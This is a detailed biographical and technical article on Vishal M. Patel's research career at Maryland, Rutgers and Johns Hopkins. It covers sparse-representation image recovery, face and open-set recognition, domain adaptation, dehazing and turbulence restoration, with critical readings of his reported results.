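# Vishal M. Patel: career and research from Maryland and Rutgers to Johns Hopkins

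## Education and the 2010 Maryland dissertation

Vishal M. Patel is an associate professor of electrical and computer engineering at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore. He works on computer vision, biomedical image analysis and biometrics, which is the recognition of people by bodily or behavioural traits such as face, gait or touch. He was on the research faculty of the University of Maryland from 2010 to 2015, taught at Rutgers University in New Jersey from 2015 to 2018, and has been at Johns Hopkins since then. His rank is taken from his biography on the 2026 lecture page for *Generative Biometrics*, from the IAPR/IEEE Winter School on Biometrics.

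Patel earned two bachelor's degrees from North Carolina State University in 2004, one in electrical engineering and one in applied mathematics (with honors), and a master's degree in applied mathematics there in 2005, according to the University of Maryland's *Vishal Patel chosen for the A. Walter Tyson Assistant Professorship Award* (2016). He then completed a doctorate in electrical engineering at Maryland in 2010. His adviser, as the University of Maryland's *ECE Alumnus Vishal Patel Wins 2021 Early CAREER Award* also records, was Rama Chellappa, who had been publishing on machine recognition of faces since the 1990s.

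Besides Chellappa, the late Dennis M. Healy Jr. supervised some of Patel's doctoral research, according to Patel's dissertation, *Sparse and Redundant Representations for Inverse Problems and Recognition* (2010), which is partly dedicated to Healy's memory. Judging by the bibliography, Healy probably supervised the work on deblurring, image recovery and radar. He co-wrote the papers behind those chapters, all of them with Glenn Easley, who later sat on Patel's committee. Patel wrote the papers on recognising military vehicles with Chellappa and Nasser Nasrabadi.

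### Sparse representation

The whole dissertation is based on sparse representation, which describes a signal by combining a few elements from a larger set. For example, a second of recorded piano music may take tens of thousands of numbers to store, but if the pianist played a single three-note chord, the notes and their loudness describe it almost completely. The larger set, here all the notes on the keyboard, is called the dictionary, and its elements are called atoms. In symbols, a signal x of N numbers is a weighted sum of atoms in which only K of the weights are nonzero, with K much smaller than N. "Redundant", the other adjective in the title, means that the dictionary holds more atoms than it needs, so the same signal has many possible descriptions and a short one is more likely to be among them.

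Photographs are rarely sparse in this exact sense. But their weights, sorted from largest to smallest, usually decrease quickly, so a few large weights are enough to approximate the image well.

Sparsity helps most when data are missing. If an instrument takes far fewer measurements than the image has pixels, infinitely many images fit the measurements. The usual least-squares method picks the one with the smallest total energy, which is generally not sparse and often looks wrong. Picking the image with the fewest nonzero weights would be better, but that means trying every possible combination of atoms, which is infeasible at realistic sizes. Minimising the sum of the absolute values of the weights is efficient, and in many practical cases it gives the same answer as the exhaustive search. The theory of when this works, compressed sensing, was about four years old when Patel graduated.

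### Deblurring, scanning and radar

Three of the dissertation's four parts are about recovering images from damaged or incomplete data, and one of these covers deblurring. Blur nearly erases some of an image's fine detail, so undoing it means dividing by numbers close to zero, which magnifies the noise. Patel damped that division and then removed some of the remaining noise with shearlets, which are long, thin functions in many orientations that suit the edges in a photograph. For an image that is smooth apart from its edges, the squared error of an approximation that keeps only the M largest coefficients shrinks roughly as 1/M with wavelets, the standard choice at the time, and nearly as 1/M² with shearlets. His method beat the best rival in all six tests, by a slight margin of at most 0.24 decibels in four and by 0.62 and 0.70 decibels in the other two.

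The part on scanning covers instruments such as MRI machines, which record an image's frequencies rather than its pixels. Many images consist largely of flat patches, so the differences between neighbouring pixels are sparse, meaning mostly zero. Patel recovered the horizontal and vertical differences separately, then solved for the image that fitted both. With 94.6% of the frequency samples missing, he reconstructed a standard test picture, an artificial cross-section of a head, almost perfectly, while an established method failed. That picture is made entirely of flat patches, so it is close to the ideal case for this method.

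The radar part of the dissertation covers synthetic aperture radar, in which a moving antenna sends out pulses at regular intervals and a computer combines the echoes as if a much longer antenna had received them. Patel proposed sending fewer pulses, at random or slightly irregular times. Dropping pulses in a regular pattern produces strong false copies of each target, but dropping them at random smears those copies into something like noise, which a search for the sparsest scene can remove.

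Patel simulated eleven equally bright point targets at a resolution of about 1.1 metres and kept a random 25% of the pulses. His method produced an image as good as the conventional one made from all the data. This was a favourable test, because eleven bright points in an empty scene are about as sparse as a radar image can be. He kept 40% of the real radar data for a Saab 9000 car, 30% of a Boeing 747 data set, and half of the data for images from a public database of radar targets. With the database images, he also had to deal with speckle, the grain that makes radar images hard to describe sparsely.

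Patel listed several benefits of the scheme: less data to store on board, wider strips of ground covered per pass, and resistance to jamming, since an adversary cannot easily fake echoes of pulses whose timing is unpredictable. The scheme needed no new hardware. He acknowledged that nobody had proved that such pulse patterns meet the conditions of the theory. He measured the interference from each pattern instead, and wrote that systematic studies were needed before the scheme could be used in the field.

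### One dictionary per person

Chapter 6 moves from image recovery to face recognition, the subject closest to Patel's later career. The task is to decide which of several enrolled people a new photograph shows.

The method first turns every photograph into a long column of pixel values and groups the columns by person. It then learns a separate dictionary for each person with K-SVD, an existing algorithm. Given one person's training images B, K-SVD searches for a dictionary D and a table of weights Γ that make the total squared error of B − DΓ as small as possible, while no image may use more than a fixed number of atoms. It starts from a rough dictionary, for instance a few of the photographs themselves, and alternates between two steps:

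1. Hold the dictionary fixed and find a sparse set of weights for each training image.
2. Go through the atoms one at a time. For each atom, take the images that use it, subtract what all the other atoms contribute, and replace the atom with the single pattern that best accounts for what is left. A standard matrix operation, the singular value decomposition, finds that pattern and gives the algorithm the last part of its name.

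The two steps repeat until the result settles. In most experiments Patel used 15 atoms per person.

Recognition is then quick. For a test face y and each person i, the method projects y onto that person's dictionary to find the combination of atoms closest to y. The part of y that the projection doesn't reproduce is the reconstruction error, or residual, rᵢ. Alice's atoms should reproduce a new photograph of Alice well and a photograph of Bob badly, so the method chooses the person with the smallest residual. The sparsity limit applies only during training. All 15 atoms can contribute at test time, so this step measures the distance from the face to a small subspace for each person.

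Patel treated sparse representation-based classification (SRC), which Wright and colleagues had recently introduced, as the state-of-the-art competing method. SRC puts all the training photographs into one large set rather than learning a dictionary. It then looks for a sparse combination of them that reproduces the test face and checks whose photographs account for it best. Patel objected that with 100 people and 30 photographs each, every test requires solving a problem with 3,000 columns. He also objected that SRC needs training photographs covering all the lighting that will appear in later test images, while a real system may have only one picture of each person.

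His answer to the lighting problem was to manufacture the missing pictures. From a single photograph he estimated how much light each part of the face reflects, combined that with the average shape of a human face, and computed how the person would look with the lamp elsewhere. He also added mirror images. The extra pictures went into his own training sets and not into those of his rivals, which matters for reading the results:

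| Test | Patel's method | SRC | Extra training images per person, Patel's method only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extended Yale B, 32 photographs per person | 99.17% | 98.1% | 32 mirror images |
| AR, 7 photographs per person | 93.7% | 94.7% | 49 relit or mirrored images |
| Extended Yale B, 1 photograph per person | 75.89% | 42.37% | 15 relit or mirrored images |

The Extended Yale B results make it hard to say which method is most accurate. The dataset has 2,414 frontal photographs of 38 people under controlled lighting. Half were used for training, leaving about 1,200 for testing, so Patel's method led SRC by about thirteen photographs. Patel took SRC's score from Wright and colleagues' paper instead of running SRC himself, and the two methods may well have been tested on different random splits. A simpler method that fits principal components to each person separately scored 98.83%, only about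 four photographs behind Patel's.

On the AR database, from which Patel used images of 50 men and 50 women, his method scored one point lower than SRC despite using extra images, and two points lower than a support vector machine, a standard classifier that scored 95.7%. He called AR substantially more challenging than the Yale photographs.

The single-photograph test has by far the largest gap but is also the least equal comparison. Patel's method learned from sixteen images of each person and SRC from one, so most of the gap could come from the relighting. Patel gave no score for SRC trained on the same sixteen images, which would show how much the relighting and the dictionaries each contributed. Oddly, SRC's accuracy fell from 42.37% with one photograph to 37.20% with three, while that of Patel's method rose from 75.89% to 85.18%. Still, a system that has only one photograph of each person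 can use relighting, and the test shows that relighting and dictionaries together worked much better than SRC on the original photograph.

Another experiment in the chapter comes closer to testing the dictionaries alone. Patel kept SRC's decision procedure but replaced each person's 32 photographs with 15 learned atoms, cutting the size of the problem by more than half. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 96.77% to 96.01%, when the images kept enough detail, at 504 numbers each, but it fell from 86.5% to 75.71% when they were reduced to 30 numbers. Neither result suggests that learning a dictionary makes SRC more accurate. The stronger case for Patel's method is its speed. On an ordinary processor of the time, it took about 0.3 seconds to learn one person's dictionary and 0.01 seconds to recognise a face among 38 people.

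### Rejecting a stranger

All of these scores assume closed-set recognition, in which every test image shows someone in the training set. Choosing the smallest residual always produces a name, even when the image shows a stranger or no person at all. Open-set recognition allows for test images from outside the training classes. In *Sparse Representation-based Open Set Recognition*, Zhang and Patel (2017) gave the example of a classifier trained on K animal species, which should identify animals of those species and reject any others.

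The dissertation already had a simple rule for declining. For each enrolled person i, Patel defined a score

sᵢ = 1 / ‖rᵢ‖²,

one divided by the squared length of the residual, so that a good fit gives a high score. He then divided the best score by the second best to get a ratio λ. If λ reaches a chosen threshold, the system accepts the face and gives the name; otherwise it rejects the image.

In his worked example, the ratio of the second-best candidate's squared residual to the best candidate's was 26.29 for a valid photograph of an enrolled person. For an invalid image it was 1.17, because the two best candidates fitted almost equally badly. Any threshold between these two values sorts both images correctly.

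λ measures how much better the best candidate fits than the next one, so it can be high even when the best fit is poor. Suppose Alice is enrolled and her own photograph leaves a squared residual of 2 on her dictionary and 52 on the next best, a ratio of 26. A stranger who looks rather like Alice leaves 10 on her dictionary and 260 on the next best. The ratio is again 26, so the system accepts the stranger as Alice, although the residual on her dictionary is five times larger. The rule works well on images that resemble nobody in particular, because their errors are large and similar for everyone. It is weakest against lookalikes, which are probably the most important case for a security system. The rule can also reject a legitimate user. If Alice's twin sister is enrolled too, both dictionaries fit Alice's face well, so the ratio falls towards 1 and the system rejects Alice.

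Writing with Zhang, Patel later conceded that rejection rules of this kind, including one that uses the ratio of the two highest scores, were designed to reject non-face images and "do not work well on general open set recognition problems". They instead used the statistics of extreme values to judge the size of the errors themselves.

Patel had already moved some way in that direction in Chapter 7 of the dissertation, for a different task, identifying military vehicles in infrared images. He warned that a signal may have a short description in several dictionaries at once, so the residual alone may not reliably identify its class. He therefore combined the residual with a measure of how differently the same atoms are weighted in two images. He also suggested rejecting any image whose combined distance from every known class was too large. Unlike λ, this test is absolute, so it could reject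 a lookalike that fits poorly.

He reported experiments there only on naming the vehicle, not on rejection. The better of his two versions was right 94.80% of the time with ten vehicle types and images from favourable conditions. On images with different weather, backgrounds and clutter, its accuracy fell to 76.19%, slightly above two older neural-network methods at 75.58% and 75.12%. The training images for this harder test came from the favourable set.

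## From Maryland research scientist to Rutgers professor, 2010 to 2018

After his doctorate, Patel stayed at Maryland for five years on the research faculty of the University of Maryland Institute for Advanced Computer Studies (UMIACS). In 2010 he received a postdoctoral fellowship from Oak Ridge Associated Universities (ORAU), a university consortium, according to the University of Maryland. He kept working with Chellappa, and in 2013 they published a short book on the subjects of his dissertation, *Sparse Representations and Compressive Sensing for Imaging and Vision*.

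The titles of his papers show how his methods changed over the next few years. ML Anthology's *Patel, Vishal M* lists his papers at machine learning and computer vision conferences. Every title it lists from 2012 and 2013 contains "sparse", "sparsity" or a form of "dictionary". Three of the four titles from 2018 describe a neural network.

### One dictionary for two domains

The face recognition method in the dissertation works best when new images resemble the training images, which they often don't. A classifier trained on catalogue photographs of mugs and chairs may do badly on webcam pictures of the same objects, because the lighting, background and sharpness differ. Domain adaptation means making a model trained on one kind of data (the source domain) work on another (the target domain), usually with few labelled examples from the target.

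Shekhar, Patel and colleagues (2013), in *Generalized Domain-Adaptive Dictionaries*, learned a single dictionary for both domains. Each domain gets its own projection, a matrix that maps its images into a common space with fewer dimensions. If Y₁ and Y₂ hold the images from the two domains, the method looks for projections P₁ and P₂, one dictionary D, and sparse weights X₁ and X₂ such that

P₁Y₁ ≈ DX₁ and P₂Y₂ ≈ DX₂.

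The same atoms then describe a mug in either kind of photograph. The projections must also preserve most of the original data, because a projection that turned every image into zeros would satisfy both equations perfectly but be useless.

Other methods also used dictionaries for this problem. Patel had co-written a 2012 paper with Qiang Qiu that aligned the dictionaries of the two domains, and Ni and colleagues generated a series of intermediate dictionaries between source and target. *Cross-Domain Visual Recognition via Domain Adaptive Dictionary Learning* (2018) compares these methods and explains that researchers preferred dictionaries to principal components because atoms, unlike principal components, need not be at right angles to each other. This gives a dictionary more freedom to fit both domains.

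Shekhar and colleagues reported that the shared dictionary matched or outperformed its best competitors in recognition experiments. While at Maryland, Patel also co-wrote a monograph on the wider subject, *Domain Adaptation for Visual Recognition*, with Gopalan, Li and others. Deep networks later became the main approach in this area too, and by 2020 he was adapting neural object detectors to haze and rain.

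### Recognising a phone's owner by touch

A PIN protects a phone only at login, so anyone who picks up an unlocked phone can use it. Active authentication checks the user's identity continuously during use. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2015), in *Touch Gesture-Based Active User Authentication Using Dictionaries*, did this with the gestures people make on the screen anyway. (The lead author, Heng Zhang, is not the He Zhang with whom Patel wrote on open-set recognition.)

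They built linear and kernel dictionaries from the gestures. A linear dictionary adds its atoms together directly. A kernel dictionary does the same after implicitly mapping the data into a space with many more dimensions, where two users' gestures may separate even if they overlap in the original measurements. They tested the method on a dataset they had collected and two public ones.

Maryland researchers also combined touch with face recognition. UM Ventures, which commercialises the university's inventions, describes a method that improves accuracy by fusing touch gestures with front-camera images, using sparse or low-rank representations. The two inputs should complement each other, since a phone lying on a table may have no view of the user's face, and someone reading may not touch the screen for a while. The software also adapts to the user's behaviour over time. That probably helps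 when habits change, but if the system wrongly accepts a few of a thief's swipes, it may start to learn from them.

### Deep features for faces

Patel's face recognition methods changed around the time he moved to Rutgers in 2015. In *Unconstrained Face Verification using Deep CNN Features*, Chen, Patel and Chellappa (2015) replaced dictionaries with a convolutional neural network, which passes an image through many layers of small learned filters. They used the network for verification, the task of deciding whether two sets of images show the same person.

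They trained the network to name the person in each of 490,356 public photographs of 10,548 people. Training took about nine days on one graphics processor. They then discarded the layer that produces the names and kept the 320 numbers that feed into it. These numbers can also describe the faces of people who weren't in the training set, so the system doesn't need a separate dictionary for each person.

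To compare two faces with descriptions x₁ and x₂, the method uses the score

log [ P(x₁, x₂ | same person) / P(x₁, x₂ | different people) ].

A high score means the pair is much more likely if both images show the same person than if they show different people. The underlying model treats each description as the sum of one part due to identity and another due to pose, lighting and other variation.

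The main test was IJB-A, a set of images and video frames of 500 people, many taken at extreme angles or in poor light. Chen and colleagues used 333 people for tuning and the other 167 for testing, and repeated this with ten random splits. The table gives the share of genuine pairs that each version accepted when it accepted 1% of false pairs.

| Version | Genuine pairs accepted |
|---|---|
| Network features alone | 57.3% |
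| Network tuned on IJB-A faces | 64.0% |
| Learned comparison score, new activation function and extra cropped images added | 78.7% |
| Colour images and larger face regions added | 81.8% |
| Scores of the last two versions summed | 83.8% |

The last two results came after the paper was accepted. A rival system that combined seven networks scored 73.2%. The largest gain, from 64.0% to 78.7%, came from three changes made at once, so it isn't clear how much the comparison score contributed.

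On a larger version of the same benchmark, the 78.7% system accepted 87.6% of genuine pairs, while two off-the-shelf face matchers accepted 58.1% and 46.7%. Some of that lead came from tuning on the benchmark's training faces. Without tuning, the network accepted 64.9%, still more than either matcher.

The system was less impressive on Labeled Faces in the Wild, an older and easier test, where it scored 97.45%, against 99.20% for humans and 99.63% for Google's FaceNet. But FaceNet was trained on 260 million private images, over 500 times as many as this system. The network also performed poorly when matching a single profile photograph to a set of nearly frontal ones. Chen and colleagues suggested creating extra views with a 3D face model, an approach similar to the relighting in Patel's dissertation.

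### The Rutgers post and its funding

Rutgers named Patel an A. Walter Tyson Assistant Professor in 2016. Tyson, a 1952 graduate of its engineering school, had set up a fund to recruit promising junior faculty. The money offsets the school's spending on them, and in Patel's case went towards the start-up package the school had already promised him, according to the University of Maryland. He still held the title in 2018, according to the Cross-Domain Biometric Recognition Workshop's *Prof. Vishal Patel*.

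In 2016 he also won an Office of Naval Research Young Investigator award, which supports academics early in their careers. The University of Maryland mentioned the award in two announcements without naming the project.

The National Science Foundation (NSF) funded a two-year project that Patel ran jointly with Johns Hopkins, where he would move in 2018. He was the principal investigator at Rutgers, whose share was $249,152. Rutgers University's *Sparse and Low Rank Methods for Imbalanced and Heterogeneous Data* describes two aims but does not name the Hopkins lead. The first was to handle training sets in which some patterns are common and others rare. The researchers planned to balance these sets by combining a few representatives of the common patterns with all the rare ones. The second aim was to learn one hidden representation for data from several domains or sensors, much like the shared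 dictionary of 2013.

For their papers on open-set recognition and haze removal, Zhang and Patel acknowledged a grant from the Army Research Office instead.

### Open-set recognition with extreme values

The dissertation's ratio rule could accept a lookalike. In 2017 Zhang and Patel replaced it with a test of whether the errors themselves are unusual for a known class.

They started from SRC and computed each class's reconstruction error using only the weights on that class's images. The class with the smallest error becomes the candidate. The method then uses the candidate's error (the matched error) and the sum of the other classes' errors (the non-matched sum).

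An idealised example with six known classes and a test image scaled to length 1 shows why both are useful. If the image belongs to a known class and all the weight falls on that class, the matched error is 0. The other five classes reproduce none of the image, so each has an error of 1 and the non-matched sum is 5. If the image instead comes from an unknown class and the weight spreads evenly, so that each class reproduces exactly a sixth of the image, every error is 5/6. The matched error is then 0.83 and the non-matched sum is 4.17. The unknown image has a larger matched error and a smaller non-matched sum.

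To set a limit on the error, the system needs examples of the errors that genuine members of a class produce. An image already in the dictionary would reproduce itself, so Zhang and Patel repeatedly set aside a random 20% of the training images, used the other 80% as the dictionary, and recorded the errors on the 20%.

Nobody knows the full distribution of these errors, but only its extreme end matters here. *Deep CNN-based Multi-task Learning for Open-Set Recognition* (2019), a later paper that uses the same idea, explains that no unknown images are available during training and that the errors of known and unknown images overlap, so the best cut-off must lie among the largest errors of the known classes.

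Extreme value theory, the statistics of the tails of distributions, supplies a formula for that region. For a wide range of distributions, if u is a high enough threshold, the chance that an error Z exceeds u by more than z, given that it exceeds u at all, is approximately

P(Z > u + z | Z > u) ≈ (1 + ξz/σ)^(−1/ξ).

This is the generalised Pareto distribution. The parameter σ sets its scale, and ξ sets how slowly its tail decays. With σ = 1 and ξ = 0.5, for example, a quarter of the errors above u exceed it by more than 2. Zhang and Patel fitted one distribution to each class's matched errors and another to its non-matched sums. They first reversed the sign of the sums, because small sums are the suspicious ones.

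For a new image, the fitted curves turn the two quantities into probabilities, Gₘ for the matched error and Gₙ for the non-matched sum, which rise towards 1 as the value becomes more extreme. The system computes

S = Gₘ + wGₙ

and rejects the image if S is above a threshold. Otherwise it gives the image the candidate's label. The weight w is (1 − openness)/3, where openness is 0 if every test class is known and grows with the number of unknown classes. With 10 known and 28 unknown people, openness is 0.35 and w is about 0.22.

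This weight is awkward in practice because no one can know in advance how many unknown classes a system will encounter. Zhang and Patel also set the rejection threshold empirically for each dataset, with base values from 0.006 to 0.1.

They tested the method on handwritten digits, faces and two collections of object photographs, repeating each experiment 50 times. Overall, it beat the dissertation's ratio rule, SRC's own rejection rule, a plain threshold on the error, and W-SVM, a support vector machine with extreme-value calibration that they treated as the state of the art. On faces, it performed significantly worse when they left out the non-matched sum.

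An independent comparison was less favourable. Geng, Huang and Chen (2018), in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*, objected to setting thresholds from the openness of the problem and chose them using the known classes alone. They scored eight methods by F-measure, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 100. These are the results with the most unknown classes:

| Dataset | Unknown classes | Zhang and Patel's method | W-SVM | Best of the eight |
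|---|---|---|---|---|
| LETTER (printed letters) | 16 | 66.50 | 85.72 | 86.21 |
| PENDIGITS (handwritten digits) | 5 | 93.53 | 88.39 | 98.43 |
| COIL20 (objects) | 10 | 96.45 | 84.54 | 96.45 |
| Extended Yale B (faces) | 28 | 81.38 | 83.44 | 86.63 |

The sparse method was the best of the eight on objects and second best on handwritten digits. On letters it scored far below W-SVM, and much of the shortfall came from SRC itself, since the method scored only 84.21 even with no unknown classes, against 95.64 for W-SVM. On faces W-SVM scored slightly higher, which reverses Zhang and Patel's result, but the gap is small compared with the variation between runs, and the comparison used compressed versions of the images. Geng and Chen's own method scored highest on letters and digits.

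Another problem with all methods of this type, according to Geng and colleagues, is that extreme value theory gives no principled way to choose how much of the distribution counts as the tail. Zhang and Patel chose the tail size by cross-validation and got values from 10% to 39%. The formula holds for very high thresholds, so it is doubtful that it still applies at 39%.

Zhang and Patel wrote that their method fails when pose, lighting or resolution varies greatly, because a face is then no longer a simple combination of the training faces. It also needs training images that cover the test conditions. They left open the problem of having only one or a few images per class.

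In *C2AE* (2019), Oza and Patel replaced the sparse step with a deep network that reconstructed the image, but still modelled the tail of the reconstruction errors with a generalised Pareto distribution.

### Removing haze from a photograph

In Zhang and Patel (2018), *Densely Connected Pyramid Dehazing Network*, the network is built around a physical equation. Haze dims the light coming from an object and adds scattered light from the surrounding air. At each pixel,

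I = Jt + A(1 − t),

where I is the brightness in the photograph, J is the brightness without haze, and A is the brightness of the surrounding light. The transmission t is the fraction of the object's light that reaches the camera. In uniform haze t = e^(−βd), so it falls as the distance d grows, and β measures how thick the haze is.

Suppose a dark wall has J = 0.2, half its light gets through, and A = 1. The camera records 0.2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 0.6, so the wall looks pale grey. Rearranging the equation recovers the original:

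J = (I − A(1 − t)) / t = (0.6 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.2.

The photograph supplies only I, so the method must estimate t and A. Mistakes in t matter most for distant objects. If the method estimates t for the wall as 0.6 instead of 0.5, it recovers a brightness of 0.33 instead of 0.2. For a wall so far away that t is only 0.1, an estimate of 0.12 causes the same error.

Earlier learning-based methods mostly estimated t and used a rule of thumb for A. Zhang and Patel used one network for t and another for A. They built the rearranged equation into the system as a fixed step, so training could use errors in the final picture to correct both networks. Training everything from scratch was slow, so they trained the parts separately first and then together.

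The network for t has three main features:

- It pools information at four scales, the "pyramid" of the title, so that it takes account of large objects as well as fine detail.
- Its training penalises errors at edges in particular, because a blurred transmission map leaves halos around objects.
- A further network, the discriminator, learns to tell true pairs of transmission map and clear image from estimated ones. This pushes the system to produce maps and images whose structures agree.

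Real hazy photographs rarely come with a haze-free copy of the same scene. Zhang and Patel therefore used the equation to add four kinds of haze to each of 1,000 indoor images with known distances, which gave 4,000 training images. They measured success by structural similarity, which is 1 for a perfect copy.

| Test set | Hazy input | Best of five rivals | Without the three features | Full network |
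|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 images from the training collection's source | 0.7041 | 0.8842 | 0.9252 | 0.9560 |
| 200 images from two other collections | 0.6593 | 0.8325 | 0.8474 | 0.8746 |

The network's lead over its best rival fell from 0.072 on images similar to its training set to 0.042 on unfamiliar collections, so part of its advantage came from that similarity. The three features account for less than half of the first lead and about two thirds of the second. Both test sets use artificial haze that follows the same equation as the network. Zhang and Patel could compare results on real outdoor haze only by eye, and they judged their colours more realistic than those of the closest rival.

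The network also treats A as constant across the whole picture, which is inaccurate for a street at night with many lamps. *Nighttime Dehaze-Enhancement* (2022) still called the network state of the art and reused the part that estimates t, applying it to an image with the effect of the lighting separated out. By then Patel's own restoration work had moved on to transformers, a newer type of neural network, and to single models that handle several kinds of bad weather.

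## Johns Hopkins since 2018: the laboratory and its research

Patel joined the Department of Electrical and Computer Engineering at Johns Hopkins in 2018. He was still an assistant professor in March 2021, when the university announced that he had won an NSF CAREER award, a grant for promising early-career academics. India-West reported the announcement in *Johns Hopkins University Computer Engineering Professor Vishal Patel Receives NSF CAREER Award*. The University of Maryland described him as an associate professor in July 2021, so he was probably promoted between March and July.

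He runs the department's Vision and Image Understanding (Hopkins-VIU) Lab. On its website, the lab stresses the need for "strong reasoning abilities about the visual world" and lists subjects including image restoration, biometrics, crowd analysis and medical imaging. Its early students included Xing Di, Vishwanath Sindagi, Pramuditha Perera and Mahdi Abavisani. Patel still writes papers with Chellappa and works with Shameema Sikder and S. Swaroop Vedula on videos of eye surgery.

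In March 2026, Patel's page on dblp, a computer science bibliography, listed 98 journal articles, 273 conference papers and 253 preprints. These figures count many papers twice, because preprints often appear later at conferences. The page lists 37 conference papers for 2025, and ML Anthology lists at least nine others from that year. Patel's name usually comes last or nearly last, as is customary for the head of a lab.

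### Rejecting unknown classes with a decoder

One of the lab's first projects at Hopkins continued his work on open-set recognition. The sparse method of 2017 rejected an image if the training images reproduced it badly. In *C2AE*, Oza and Patel kept that idea but trained a neural network to do the reproducing. The method has four steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the known classes. Its first part, the encoder, turns an image into a compact description z, and its second part turns z into a class.
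2. Freeze the encoder and train a decoder to rebuild the image from z and a class label. With the correct label, the decoder should return the original image. With a wrong label, it should return a different image from another class.
3. Measure the reconstruction errors on the training images, once with correct labels and once with wrong ones. Use the two sets of errors to choose a threshold.
4. For a new image, try every label in turn. If even the smallest error is above the threshold, reject the image. Otherwise, give it the class that the classifier chose in the first place.

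The label l enters the decoder through the formula

z_l = γ_l ⊙ z + β_l,

where ⊙ means multiplying number by number. Two small networks compute γ and β from the label, so each label stretches and shifts the description in its own way.

The wrong labels stand in for unknown classes. If the known classes are dogs, seals and penguins, every label is wrong for a photograph of a fox, and all three reconstructions should be poor. But the training images all come from known classes, so this only imitates the real problem. If the encoder encodes a fox almost exactly as it does a dog, the label "dog" may still produce a good reconstruction.

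To set the threshold τ, Oza and Patel minimised the estimated chance of a mistake:

(1 − p) × P(matching error > τ) + p × P(non-matching error < τ).

Here p is the assumed share of unknown images. If p is 0.2 and a threshold rejects 5% of known images and accepts 10% of unknown ones, the total error is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 10% = 6%. The method estimates both probabilities with extreme value theory, as the 2017 method did.

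Oza and Patel set p from the openness of the test, like the weight in the 2017 method. But in their face experiment, fixing p at 0.5 worked nearly as well.

That experiment used 12 people as the known classes and between 18 and 5,705 others as strangers. C2AE's F-measure stayed fairly stable as the number of strangers grew, and it beat both the 2017 method and W-SVM, even though all three used features from the same encoder. Without training on wrong labels, performance fell quickly as strangers were added. The method's main practical drawback is that it is slow, because it must run the decoder once for every known class.

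### How much the decoder helped

Oza and Patel also tested how well the errors separate known from unknown images across all thresholds. They used AUROC, the chance that the system rates a random known image as more familiar than a random unknown one. Guessing gives 50 and perfect separation gives 100. The table compares C2AE with an ordinary classifier that rejects an image when its confidence in every class is low, first as earlier researchers had trained it and then with better training.

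| Dataset | Ordinary classifier, original training | C2AE | Ordinary classifier, better training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 97.8 | 98.9 | 99.3 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 88.6 | 92.2 | 97.1 |
| CIFAR10 (animals and vehicles) | 67.7 | 89.5 | 93.6 |
| CIFAR+10 (10 unknown classes) | 81.6 | 95.5 | 97.9 |
| CIFAR+50 (50 unknown classes) | 80.5 | 93.7 | 96.5 |
| TinyImageNet (180 unknown classes) | 57.7 | 74.8 | 83.0 |

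In 2019 the results looked like a large advance, especially on photographs of objects. The last column comes from *Open-Set Recognition* by Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), who found that the original classifier was a weak baseline. It had been trained for only 30 epochs, or passes through the data. They trained the same kind of network for 600 epochs on more heavily altered copies of the images.

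Vaze and colleagues also changed how the classifier measures confidence. A classifier first gives each class a raw score, then converts the scores into probabilities. This conversion discards the scores' overall size. With two classes, raw scores of 2 and 0 give the same probabilities as 10 and 8, 88% and 12%. Unknown images tend to produce smaller raw scores, so they used the largest raw score instead of the largest probability.

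The improved classifier beat C2AE on all six datasets. On TinyImageNet, 200 epochs with a better learning schedule were enough to match C2AE's score of 74.8. Across datasets and methods, accuracy on known classes correlated with AUROC at 0.95, so a classifier that is better at recognizing known classes is usually also better at detecting unknown ones.

Vaze and colleagues didn't retrain C2AE in the same way, which might have improved it too. But when they retrained a stronger specialised method, its average score differed from the ordinary classifier's by only 0.03 points. Much of C2AE's original lead therefore probably came from the weak comparison rather than the decoder. Researchers continued to work on reconstruction methods, and *Class-Specific Semantic Reconstruction for Open Set Recognition* (2022) still included C2AE in its comparisons.

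Ordinary classifiers still have difficulty with unknown classes that resemble known ones, which were also the weak point of the rejection rule in Patel's dissertation. On photographs of birds, the improved classifier scored 88.3 when the unknown species looked different from the known ones and 79.3 when they looked similar.

### Faces seen through turbulent air

The CAREER award paid for work on image restoration. How much air bends light depends on the air's temperature, so distant objects shimmer and blur when warm and cool air mix. Patel's project, "Seeing Through Atmospheric Turbulence", was to receive $500,000 over five years to develop neural networks that correct this distortion in visible and infrared images. Planned uses included surveillance, traffic monitoring and astronomy.

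Much of the money would support his doctoral students, according to India-West. The project also included workshops, seminars and lab visits for pupils from disadvantaged public middle and high schools in Baltimore.

A year later, Nair, Mei and Patel (2022), in *AT-DDPM*, applied a diffusion model to the problem. Their acknowledgements name IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, and not the CAREER award, so it isn't clear that the project paid for this method. They described a distorted image T as

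T = D(H(I)) + n,

where I is the clean image, H blurs it, D bends it and n is noise. Both H and D vary randomly, so many different faces could have produced the same distorted picture.

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. In training, it receives a mixture

y_t = √a · y₀ + √(1 − a) · ε,

where y₀ is a clean face, ε is random noise and a falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number t rises. The network learns to predict ε. To create a face, it usually starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. For restoration, the network also receives the distorted photograph at every step, as a guide.

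Nair and colleagues made two main changes:

- They trained in stages. They began with networks that had already learned to generate faces and to sharpen low-resolution ones, and then adapted them to turbulence. During the last stage, an extra penalty pushed the network to treat a badly distorted face and a mildly distorted one in the same way.
- They started the removal of noise from the distorted photograph with noise added, and not from pure noise. The early steps settle only the rough layout of a face, which the photograph already shows. They could therefore begin at step 30 of 60, and the photograph's layout also limits how far the result can drift from the real person.

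They trained on 35,000 clean face images with artificial turbulence added, and tested on two sets of real long-range images. From LRFID, they used one video frame of each of 89 people, and from BRIAR, frames of 50 people filmed from 200 and 400 metres away. A standard face recognition system then tried to match each restored face to a clear photograph. The table gives the percentage of faces for which the top match was correct.

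| Restoration method | LRFID | BRIAR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3 | 26 |
| GFPGAN, a general face restorer | 57.3 | 26 |
| LTT-GAN, by Mei and Patel | 58.5 | 20 |
| AT-DDPM | 62.2 | 32 |

On BRIAR, AT-DDPM was the only one of the seven methods tested that gave better results than leaving the images unrestored. But it correctly identified only three more faces out of 50, and the system still misidentified about two thirds of the people. Nair and colleagues acknowledged that their method can't recover the exact identity from images this bad.

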